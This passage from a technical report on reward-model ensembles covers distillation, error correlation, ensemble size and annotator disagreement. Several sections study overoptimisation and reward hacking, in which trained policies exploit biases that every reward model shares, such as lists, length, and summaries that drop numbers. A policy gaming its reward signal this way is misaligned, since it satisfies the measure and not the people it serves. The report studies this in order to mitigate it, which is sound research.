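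The third step is very different from a vote. At the start of training, the policy's implied gap h is zero on every pair. On the invented pair, the five models' gaps were −0.8, −1.2, +0.3, −1.4 and −0.9, so the squared losses are 0.64, 1.44, 0.09, 1.96 and 0.81. If this pair made up the whole batch, the policy would learn from the third model, the only one that agrees with the label, and the other four would have no influence. Averaging the five losses instead would give (h + 0.8)² plus the variance of the gaps. Since the variance does not depend on the policy, this amounts to distilling the mean gap.

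In a real batch, the teacher is the reward model that fits best across all the pairs. Early in training, this favours the model with the smallest score gaps, whether they are small because the model is less confident or only because its scores are on a smaller scale. Training on the chosen teacher also moves the policy towards it, which makes the same choice more likely next time.

The team derives this procedure from a worst-case goal, which is to maximize the policy's improvement over the starting policy as measured by the reward model that scores that improvement lowest. They state that the solution is always the best policy for one model in the set, the one whose best policy is closest to the starting policy. The proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which requires the set to include every weighted average of its members. Five separate models do not meet this requirement.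 Suppose one model scores response A 1 point above response B, and another scores B 1 point above A. Any shift towards either response is a loss under one of the models, so the worst-case solution is the starting policy, which is not the best policy for either model. In general, the worst-case solution is the best policy for a weighted average of the models. The training procedure is still reasonable as a cautious heuristic, but it does not optimize the worst-case goal exactly.

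### Summaries with a length bias

The main experiment used TL;DR, a public dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. In a gold-reward setup, the team trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences and relabelled every pair with it. The oracle tended to prefer longer summaries, choosing one at least 10% longer than the other in 61% of the relabelled pairs.

The team then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred in a fixed share of pairs, from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. On each set they trained policies with DPO, IPO, distillation from one reward model, and distillation from an ensemble of five. To build the ensemble, they drew five subsets from the training set and trained one reward model on each. The longer summary was preferred in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the pairs in these subsets, respectively.

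Every policy scored higher than the starting model under the oracle. When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every form of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When it was preferred more than 60% of the time, a single teacher did best, clearly beating DPO and IPO. DPO with the KL penalty but no reward model did no better than distillation, so the finite targets seem to matter more than the penalty.

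Every label in this experiment is correct by the oracle's standard. The team changed which pairs the policy saw but not their labels. The results therefore concern a skewed sample of correct labels and provide little evidence about the careless or mistaken labels that Wang and colleagues were trying to repair.

### Several models, or a known bias?

To find out why the ensemble helped, Fisch and colleagues recorded which teacher came closest to the policy on each training example. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the closest teacher was often one trained on data favouring long ones, and vice versa. They suggest that the ensemble helps because the policy learns from teachers that do not share the bias of its training data.

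The selection rule may produce this pattern regardless of which teacher is right. In data that favours short summaries, the shorter summary in most pairs has the better content, so content and length push the scores of a teacher that rewards length in opposite directions. That teacher's score gaps will tend to be small, and the rule favours small gaps. This would also explain where the ensemble stopped being the best method. Moving against the data's bias helps when the data favours short summaries, because the oracle favours long ones, but it hurts when the data already favours long summaries.

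The experiment lacks two comparisons that would separate the benefit of having several models from the benefit of knowing about length. One is a single teacher trained on the subset in which long and short summaries win equally often, since anyone who can build the ensemble can also build that subset. The other is five teachers trained on random subsets. The team did not have to know whether the bias favored long or short summaries, but they did have to know that length was the feature to vary. Even that is a lot to know in practice, because developers who suspect length may overlook flattery or fake links.

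Correcting for a known bias also reduces the amount of training data. If the longer summary wins in only 6,000 of 30,000 pairs (20%), a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs without repeats. The teacher with the most useful bias therefore trains on at most a quarter of the data.

The team reports in a footnote that an ensemble of checkpoints, which are copies of one reward model saved at different points in its training, brought no gain. This is the closest thing to a test without a built-in bias. Checkpoints share their data and most of their training history, so they also share most of their errors. The result counts against the kind of ensemble that takes the least compute, but it does not show how five separately trained models would perform.

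A second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness data without any added bias. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the policies' responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble against starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| One teacher against starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
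| One teacher against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Using five reward models as teachers instead of one improved the result by 0.2 percentage points. The ensemble's lead over DPO in direct comparison is larger, but a lead of that size would need almost 5,000 comparisons, excluding ties, to be two standard errors from an even split. This is the experiment with real, noisy human labels, and its results give little reason to train five teachers.

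### Later tests

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, came closer to the missing comparison. They reproduced the ensemble method with three reward models that differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layers. They were testing their own method, DRDO, which learns from one reward model's scores and from the labels at the same time. They did not compare the ensemble with DPO directly, but they compared DRDO with each. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, DRDO beat the ensemble-trained policy 78.3% of the time and the DPO policy 80.8% of the time. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the figures were 62.0% and 61.6%.

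By this measure the ensemble and DPO were about equally good. They stayed close when Nath and colleagues trained on similar summaries that annotators had compared with low confidence, where an ensemble might be expected to help most. DRDO won 79.0% of comparisons against the ensemble and 79.8% against DPO. The ensemble did somewhat better than DPO against human-written summaries, which GPT-4o preferred to the ensemble policy's in 54.4% of cases and to the DPO policy's in 58.5%, a difference of slightly less than two standard errors. Nath and colleagues used the ensemble, which others had developed, as a baseline, and baselines often receive less tuning than the method a paper proposes.

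Distillation has had mixed results since. NVIDIA trained a large production model with a related loss and a single teacher, and the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) credits the loss with preventing the overfitting seen with DPO. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, describes a more controlled test. One gold reward model both labelled responses to 120,000 prompts and served as the teacher, so the teacher was perfect by definition. The table gives each policy's win rate over its starting model on prompts similar to those in training.

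| Training loss | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Distillation, squared loss | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Distillation, KL loss | 69.1% | 78.7% |

Fisch and colleagues used the squared loss, which did much worse than DPO even with a perfect teacher. The KL loss, which is equivalent to the soft-label loss from the previous section with σ(g) as the label, came close to DPO. Both losses are smallest when h = g, so the difference must come from their gradients before the policy reaches that point. Suppose the teacher's gap is 8 and the policy's is 4 on one pair, while on another the teacher's gap is 0.5 and the policy's is −0.5. The policy already ranks the first pair correctly and with confidence, but the squared loss has a gradient four times as large on that pair as on the second. The KL loss has a gradient about fourteen times as large on the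 second pair, which the policy ranks incorrectly. Much of the squared loss's gradient may therefore go toward matching the exact size of large gaps.

The conditions of this test favoured DPO because Sun and colleagues used the best of several responses as the chosen one and a random response as the rejected one, so no label was wrong. Replacing labels with scores can help more when the labels are unreliable or the sample is skewed, as long as the teacher has not learned the same faults.

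The best evidence that an ensemble can help without a known bias comes from a method with no reward models at all. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference data into separate parts and train one policy on each with a loss similar to DPO's. They combine the policies when generating text, by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose two policies give response A probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and response B probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12. The average favours A, but the lowest values are 0.02 and 0.10, so the combined policy is five times as likely to produce B. (The full method also adjusts each policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the prompt.)

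On UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many language models, DPO's win rate over the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped. The combined policies' win rate rose and then held steady, provided they had at least two members for the models with 7 billion parameters and at least three for Llama. The combined policies' best win rates were 76.1% with Llama as the starting model and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the stronger of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation.

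Barla and colleagues did not need to know what was wrong with the data, because policies trained on different pairs tend to make mistakes in different places. However, the method does not correct the labels, so consistent labeling mistakes still affect every member of the ensemble.

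## How the gain changes with the number of models

Barla and colleagues found that two or three policies were enough to stop overoptimisation. The number of reward models needed depends on how often they make the same mistakes, because averaging removes only the mistakes they don't share.

Suppose each model's score gap on a pair is the true gap plus two errors, one common to all the models and one of the model's own. If the total error has variance s² and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, the shared error has variance cs² and each model's own error has variance (1 − c)s². Averaging M models leaves the shared error as it was and divides the variance of the own errors by M. The mean gap therefore has error variance

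s²(c + (1 − c)/M)

Suppose a pair has a true gap of 0.5, s = 1, and the errors are normally distributed. The ensemble labels the pair correctly if the mean gap is above zero. This has probability Φ(0.5/e), where e is the standard deviation of the error in the mean gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Models | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 76% | 72% | 70% |
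| 5 | 87% | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | 94% | 75% | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 76% | 71% |

Five models remove 80% of the own-error variance and ten remove 90%, whatever the value of c. The correlation determines the total possible gain.

The gain also depends on the pair's true gap. With c = 0.5, going from one model to ten raises accuracy from 84% to 91% on a pair with a true gap of 1, but only from 54% to 55% on a near-tie with a true gap of 0.1. On a pair with a true gap of 2, a single model is already 98% accurate. If the true gaps in a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, overall accuracy rises from 75% with one model to 79% with five and 80% with ten.

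### How large the error correlation is

The same formula gives the number of effective votes, M / (1 + (M − 1)c), meaning how many independent models would have an equally accurate mean. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it for nine language models from seven families. On 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, the average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the nine were equivalent to 2.18 votes, while five of the judges were equivalent to 1.96. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6.

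These judges were general-purpose models answering a prompt, not reward models trained on the same preference pairs. Kohli also measured the correlation between right-or-wrong verdicts, which tends to be lower than the correlation between scores. In the worked example, a correlation of c = 0.5 between scores produces a correlation of about 0.32 between verdicts. The correlation between the judges' scores may therefore have been higher than 0.44.

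The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate. When they are not, adding models can reduce accuracy. The best single judge in Kohli's RewardBench test was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a majority vote of all nine. However, a developer needs trusted labels to identify the best judge.

For reward models trained on the same data, the correlation seems to be higher still. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on summaries and tested them on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other language models. Single models were about 76% accurate. Averaging the scores of two models added at most about 0.7 percentage points, whether the models differed in training data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution, as in the calculation above, a gain this small implies that c is at least about 0.8.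 At c = 0.85, an unlimited number of models would raise accuracy in the worked example by less than two percentage points.

### Five models as the reward

Ensembles produce much larger gains when they supply the reward for a policy. Coste and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, to build a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label which of two responses was better for each of 46,000 prompts. They trained one set of reward models on these labels and another set on the same labels with 25% flipped.

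Two invented responses show how their three rules for combining scores (the mean, the lowest score and the variance-penalised mean) can disagree.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.60 | 1.9 | 1.88 |
| B | 2.3, 2.2, 2.4, 2.1, 2.5 | 2.30 | 2.1 | 2.29 |

Four of the five members score B higher than A, but the fifth scores A so highly that A has the higher mean. B wins under the other two rules, which are conservative in that one member's high score isn't enough to make a response win.

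In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it (70% in the paper's abstract). With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, but using either of the conservative rules did not.

Percentage gains in reward score are hard to interpret because they depend on the baseline and on the scale's zero point. Win rates show a more modest benefit: the variance-penalised ensemble beat single reward models in 57.2% of comparisons without label noise and 58.2% with it. Noise barely changed the ensemble's advantage by this measure, so the increase in reward gain from 30% to 75% may largely reflect single models scoring lower when trained on noisy labels.

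The next table gives win rates against single reward models for the smallest and largest reward models, with 25% of labels flipped.

| Use of the ensemble | Rule | 7 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Mean | 57.7% | 72.3% |
| Best-of-n | Variance-penalised | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Mean | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Variance-penalised | 59.0% | 63.1% |

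For best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the gain and the variance penalty adds a little. In reinforcement learning the penalty matters much more, and averaging alone gave almost no benefit with the smallest models. A policy in training can keep moving towards responses that one member overrates, which increases the variance between members. Coste and colleagues found that this variance grew by about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean of noisy reward models, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty.

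In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

An ensemble also spares the developer from choosing a single model. The five 44-million-parameter models had similar validation losses, and the small differences did not predict which would overoptimise. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

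Other results on conservative rules are mixed. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) found that the mean and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation performed about equally well.

### Three, four or five

Coste and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble. Final performance differed noticeably between three and four members, but in most cases very little between four and five. They concluded that four or five members would probably work best and that returns would diminish after that, although five was the largest size they tried.

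The variance formula predicts a smoother decline in the gain from each added model. Going from three models to four removes one twelfth of a single model's own-error variance, and going from four to five removes one twentieth. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the fourth model was clearly useful and the fifth almost useless. The particular models used may explain some of this gap, since one unusually good or bad member has a large effect in a group of three.

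Three experiments used more than five models. Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of two, six or ten reward models to make a single network, which they used as the reward model in reinforcement learning. Merging six models worked better than merging two. Merging ten delayed the point at which quality began to fall but did not raise peak quality. They suspect this was because they had ranked the models by accuracy, so the last four added were the weakest.

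When a developer averages scores instead of weights, adding a weaker model can still help. If all the models share the same common error, adding one to a group of M lowers the variance of the mean score as long as the new model's own-error variance is less than (2 + 1/M) times that of each existing model. For a seventh model, the limit is about 2.2 times.

In *POETS* (2026), the ensemble members are policies that share most of one network, and each implies a reward function. Performance improved as members were added, up to about eight. The researchers still used 16 in most of their experiments.

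*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest ensemble, which had 100 members. It used process reward models, which estimate at each step of a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. When the ensemble chose the best of 16 solutions, increasing its size from ten members to 100 raised the average benchmark score by about half a point, from 56.05 to 56.57.

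Qiao and colleagues also propose a compromise between taking the mean and taking the lowest score. A small network estimates how reliable each member is on the given problem. The method then multiplies each member's weight by exp(−r/τ), where r is the member's score and τ is a setting. Suppose three equally reliable members give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A very large τ gives their mean, 0.70, and a very small τ gives the lowest score, 0.40. Setting τ to 0.5 gives 0.60.

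This rule is meant to correct an error that the members share. The training labels often come from a stronger policy than the one the reward model later guides, so the members tend to overestimate the weaker policy's chances of success. Adding members can't remove that bias. Giving more weight to the lower scores can reduce it, but only where the members disagree, because if they all give 0.9, the result is 0.9 for any τ.

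### What carries over to labelling

In all these experiments on ensemble size, the ensemble supplied a reward or chose among new responses rather than relabelling a dataset. The variance formula applies to both rewards and labels, since averaging scores reduces each model's own errors in either case. But the size of the benefit can differ, because only a reward ensemble has to withstand overoptimisation. The large gains from reward ensembles are therefore a poor guide to how many more labels an ensemble would get right, and the accuracy gains that Ramé and colleagues measured on fixed pairs are a better one.

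The conservative rules work poorly for labeling preferences. If the members' own errors are equally large on every response, taking the lowest score reduces both responses' scores by the same amount on average, which doesn't help to tell them apart. The lowest of five scores also varies more than their mean. In the worked example with c = 0.5, comparing the lowest scores of five models would label the pair correctly 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the mean.

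A cautious developer might flip a label only if every model rejects it. The effect of this rule depends heavily on M. In the same example, five models would unanimously reject a wrong label about 35% of the time and a right label about 6% of the time. With ten models, the figures fall to about 24% and 2.5%. Adding models therefore means that fewer right labels are flipped, but also that more wrong labels stay in place. Flipping the labels with the lowest mean gaps, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't become stricter in this way as the ensemble grows.

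### A limit for large ensembles

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of reward models, M, grows, the true reward of a policy trained on their mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the average score over all the reward models that the training procedure could produce. The proof treats the M models as independent draws from those possible models. The expected difference between the two true rewards shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on that difference.

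The proof has three steps.

1. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.
2. Similar rewards therefore lead to similar policies. The difference in true reward between two such policies is at most a constant times the typical difference between the two rewards, measured on responses from the starting policy.
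3. The mean of M independent models typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√M, as with any average of independent draws.

This is the policy counterpart of the variance formula. The difference between r̄ and the true reward is the shared error, and the difference between one model and r̄ is that model's own error. The policy approaches the best one possible under the KL penalty if r̄ equals the true reward, or the one that the biased reward favours if r̄ is biased. The paper proves only the unbiased case, but the same steps work for the biased one.

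The theorem gives a rate, but a developer can't use it to decide how many models to train, because the constant in the second step can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score. With B = 1, this is 7.4 for β = 1 and about 5 billion for β = 0.1. The true difference may be far smaller than the bound, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, so their paper has no measured value to use instead.

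The theorem also assumes that each policy is the exact optimum for its reward. In the paper's experiments, the usual training methods fell well short of that optimum, although best-of-n came close.

For an ensemble that relabels its own training data, r̄ includes whatever every training run learns from the wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues measured this effect by swapping 25% of the training labels and training two reward models on the result. The models agreed with 45% to 49% of the swapped labels. They were about 77% accurate on validation pairs, so they would have agreed with only about 23% of wrong labels on pairs they had not seen. Training on the wrong labels roughly doubled the share of them that the models agreed with.

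Averaging the two models' scores did not solve this problem, but averaging their weights reduced the memorisation. The researchers suggest that each run memorises wrong labels through different features, and that merging the networks weakens features that only some runs have learned. Adding more models to an ensemble that averages scores would give a more precise estimate of r̄, but would not remove the effect of the memorised labels.

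### The number of models for relabelling

No published study appears to have varied the number of models while using them to relabel preference data. Wang and colleagues always used ten. *TREND* (2025), a method for learning from noisy preferences and demonstrations, uses three reward models. Each trains on the pairs in a batch that give another model the smallest loss, as these are the most likely to have correct labels. The researchers chose three because earlier work had used ensembles of that size.

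The dialogue data that Wang and colleagues relabelled give a rough estimate of how often adding models would change the sign of the mean gap. About 25% of the mean gaps were negative, and the averages for groups of 500 pairs ranged from about −2 to 4. A normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 1.4 fits these figures well. On the running-routine pair, whose mean gap was almost zero, the standard deviation between models was 0.22. If this is typical of pairs near zero, a single model's gap would have a different sign from an unlimited ensemble's mean gap on about 4% of all pairs. This would fall to about 2% with five models and just over 1% with ten.

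Nearly all these pairs have mean gaps close to zero, so flipping their labels changes accuracy little. Moving from five models to ten would change even fewer of the ensemble's decisions, and almost none among the lowest-ranked pairs.

Soft labels would change more often, but by small amounts. When a pair's reward gap is near zero, one model's estimate of the gap would typically differ from the unlimited ensemble's by 0.22, which the sigmoid turns into a difference of about 5 percentage points in the soft label. The difference falls to about 2.5 points with five models and a little under 2 with ten.

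## What agreement and disagreement among models mean

How reliable an ensemble's judgment is depends on what its models have in common. If all the models disagree with a label, the label may be wrong, or the models may all have learned the same mistake. If the models disagree with one another, their training data may have included too few similar pairs. Models often agree with one another even on pairs that people disagree about.

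### Models that differ in pretraining

Most ensembles start every member from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles whose members started from separately pretrained models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a family of Google language models, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The main tasks were the TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

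The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6. They differed much more in which response they picked from a policy's new samples. The table shows how often two of these models picked the same response.

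| Task | Pretraining of the two models | Best of 2 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Same | 85.9% | 56.7% |
| Summaries | Different | 78.1% | 40.0% |
| Dialogue | Same | 86.0% | 54.7% |
| Dialogue | Different | 81.2% | 43.6% |

Picking the better of two responses is the same task as labelling a pair. Two models with different pretraining but nearly identical validation accuracy would have given opposite labels to 22% of the summary pairs.

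Models with the same pretraining also tend to overrate the same responses. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Rescoring the picks with a model that shared the first model's pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overrating as rescoring them with a model that didn't.

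Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share the same pretraining and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, while members of a pretraining ensemble were each pretrained separately. The next table shows how often the response selected using each reward beat an ordinary sample from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble's reward is the mean of its members' scores.

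| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The agreement rates explain much of the summary results. If score gaps are normally distributed around zero, two models whose gaps have correlation ρ pick the same response with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Agreement of 85.9% then implies a correlation of 0.90, and 78.1% implies 0.77. So about 10% of the variance in a model's gaps comes from its fine-tuning run and another 13% from its pretraining. The remaining 77% is common to all the models and reflects true differences in quality as well as mistakes the models share.

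Averaging five models removes four fifths of the variance specific to each model. That variance is the 10% in a fine-tuning ensemble and the full 23% in a pretraining ensemble, so the fine-tuning ensemble should gain a little over 40% as much. It gained 2.0 points, which is 43% of the pretraining ensemble's 4.7. The match is partly luck, since win rates need not rise in proportion to the variance removed. On dialogue and with smaller models, fine-tuning ensembles did somewhat better than this calculation predicts.

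The larger T5 judge had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it may have shared their mistakes. The team repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, as the judge. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models. The pretraining ensemble's lead over the fine-tuning ensemble was significant on summaries but not on dialogue.

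### Mistakes that every member makes

Combining reward models with different pretraining reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models on dialogue, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the strength of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 and scored the trained policies with the larger T5 model. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained on single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble.

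The researchers then looked for patterns that the policies had learned. On the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the five members used alone. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When policies were trained to write factually consistent news summaries, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Summaries with fewer details have fewer chances to contain errors, and every ensemble member rewarded them.

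The lists are a particularly awkward case because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels contain little evidence of the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

A labelling ensemble faces less of this danger, because nobody is optimising the dataset's responses against it, but a shared bias can still affect many pairs. If 8% of responses are lists, and lists occur independently of each other, about 15% of pairs contain exactly one. Suppose the label on such a pair correctly favours the plain response, with a true score gap of 0.5, and every model overrates lists by 1.2. The models' gaps will then centre on −0.7. If each model's own error has a standard deviation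 of 0.2, almost every model will score the list higher. The ensemble's mean and small disagreement will look the same as they would if the label were wrong.

If the developer flips the label, the preference for lists enters the data. Reward models later trained on that data will learn the preference even if their own pretraining would not have produced it.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared mistake

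Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of an ensemble's scores can detect an error that all its members share. The proof takes only a few lines. Write each model's score for a response as

score = true quality + error

and choose any quantity h that varies from response to response. Now add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error. All the scores stay the same, so every mean, standard deviation and vote count stays the same too. In the example above, h could be 1.2 for lists and 0 for everything else, up to a constant. Either lists really are better by 1.2 than the true scores suggested, or every model overrates them by 1.2, and the scores fit both accounts equally well.

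Disagreement among models measures only the errors they do not share. With M models, the expected variance among their scores is (M − 1)/M times the variance of each model's unshared error. The error of their mean score also includes the shared error. Here are two invented ensembles of five models each.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance of each model's own error | 0.1 | 0.9 |
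| Expected variance between members | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Error variance of the mean | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The members of B disagree nine times as much by this measure, yet B's mean has less than a third of A's error variance. A developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would get the worse one. Within one ensemble, a high standard deviation can still identify the pairs on which that ensemble is less reliable, as long as the error its members share is no smaller on those pairs.

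Finding a shared error requires an outside standard, such as human experts, a calculation with a known answer or an unrelated model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4. But the outside standard also has errors, and subtracting it from every member's score makes those errors look like a mistake the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside standards can solve this problem if their errors are independent. Measuring the models' errors against each standard separately and taking the covariance of the two sets of measurements cancels the noise that either standard adds.

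Independent standards are hard to find for preference data. Afrin and Shihab kept two judges from different model families out of their ensembles and compared the judges' rankings. The correlation was 0.42 on grade-school maths problems. On open-ended prompts, where developers depend most on preference labels, it was −0.21, meaning the two judges tended to contradict each other.

The same work includes an audit of four-member ensembles, which were worth about 1.5 independent judges. That figure is probably too low because the researchers measured errors against a single outside judge, whose noise makes the members seem more alike than they are.

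### Members from different model families

Eisenstein and colleagues' five pretrained models shared an architecture and a corpus, so they could easily share the corpus's biases. Pretrained models from different developers vary more. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

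The pattern held for groups of words. Among the ten top-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had on average five about relationships, such as "Compassion", and none about individual achievement or freedom. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement or freedom. The same difference appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words before any preference training. It also persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models, built on base models from both families, with identical data and settings.

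Wang and colleagues built all ten of their reward models on Llama 2, so reordering the data for each one could not have revealed a bias that came from Llama 2 itself. In an ensemble with both Llama and Gemma members, such a bias would at least show up as disagreement. But Christian and colleagues scored one-word answers, and a difference of the size they measured may matter little when two full responses differ in correctness or detail.

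Choosing models from different families does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models make more of the same mistakes when they share a developer or architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. Picking the strongest model from each family may therefore produce a less varied ensemble than expected.

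*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example from outside reward modelling. On multiple-choice legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A preference pair has only one wrong option, so models that get the same pair wrong always vote for the same option.

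### Pairs on which people disagree

So far this report has treated each label as right or wrong by some standard, but on a contested pair, people sincerely prefer different responses. Zhang and colleagues traced most of these disagreements to matters like length and technical level. They also tested whether reward models give contested pairs smaller score gaps than agreed ones. They trained Llama 3 reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair, using the majority's choice as the label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it preferred.

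| Annotators' judgements | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejects the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Most call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Preferences conflict | 0.798 | 0.722 |
| Strong preferences conflict | 0.820 | 0.731 |

On MultiPref, the model was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones, and slightly more confident when both sides had strong preferences. On HelpSteer2, it was a little less confident about contested pairs. On both datasets, it treated contested pairs very differently from ties.

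Training on every annotator's label did not fix the problem, even though majority labels turn a 3–1 vote into the same training example as a 4–0 vote. On MultiPref it lowered the average probabilities to 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for contested ones, so the model became less confident about both. The more likely cause is that contested responses tend to differ in conspicuous ways. In one of the researchers' examples, one answer has 356 words and the other 53. A model that has learned to favour longer answers will give these two very different scores, whatever the reader's taste.

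A small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is a poor sign that people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the gap identifies contested pairs. Their models trained on majority labels reached 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Two large public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

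These were single models, not ensembles, but averaging can't correct a bias toward length that every member of an ensemble has learned. The spread between members measures how much their training runs differ, not how much people disagree.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts a mean score and a variance for each response. They trained it to reproduce the full distribution of annotators' judgements. Ranges of the score difference represent "tied", "slightly better" and "significantly better". A pair counts as likely to be contested when the variances are large compared with the difference between the means. The AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. The signal is useful but weak, and it comes from a single model trained on several annotators' judgements per pair, not from an ensemble.

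### Too little data, wrong labels and taste

A simplified example shows what an ensemble can and can't distinguish. Suppose a dataset contains N pairs of one kind, each with a long and a short answer, and 75% of the labels favour the long one. A reward model that fits these labels learns a score gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If each member of the ensemble trains on its own sample of N such pairs, the gaps will vary with a standard deviation of about

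1 / √(N × 0.75 × 0.25)

The standard deviation is 0.46 for N = 25 and 0.02 for N = 10,000, so a high value can be a sign of too little data.

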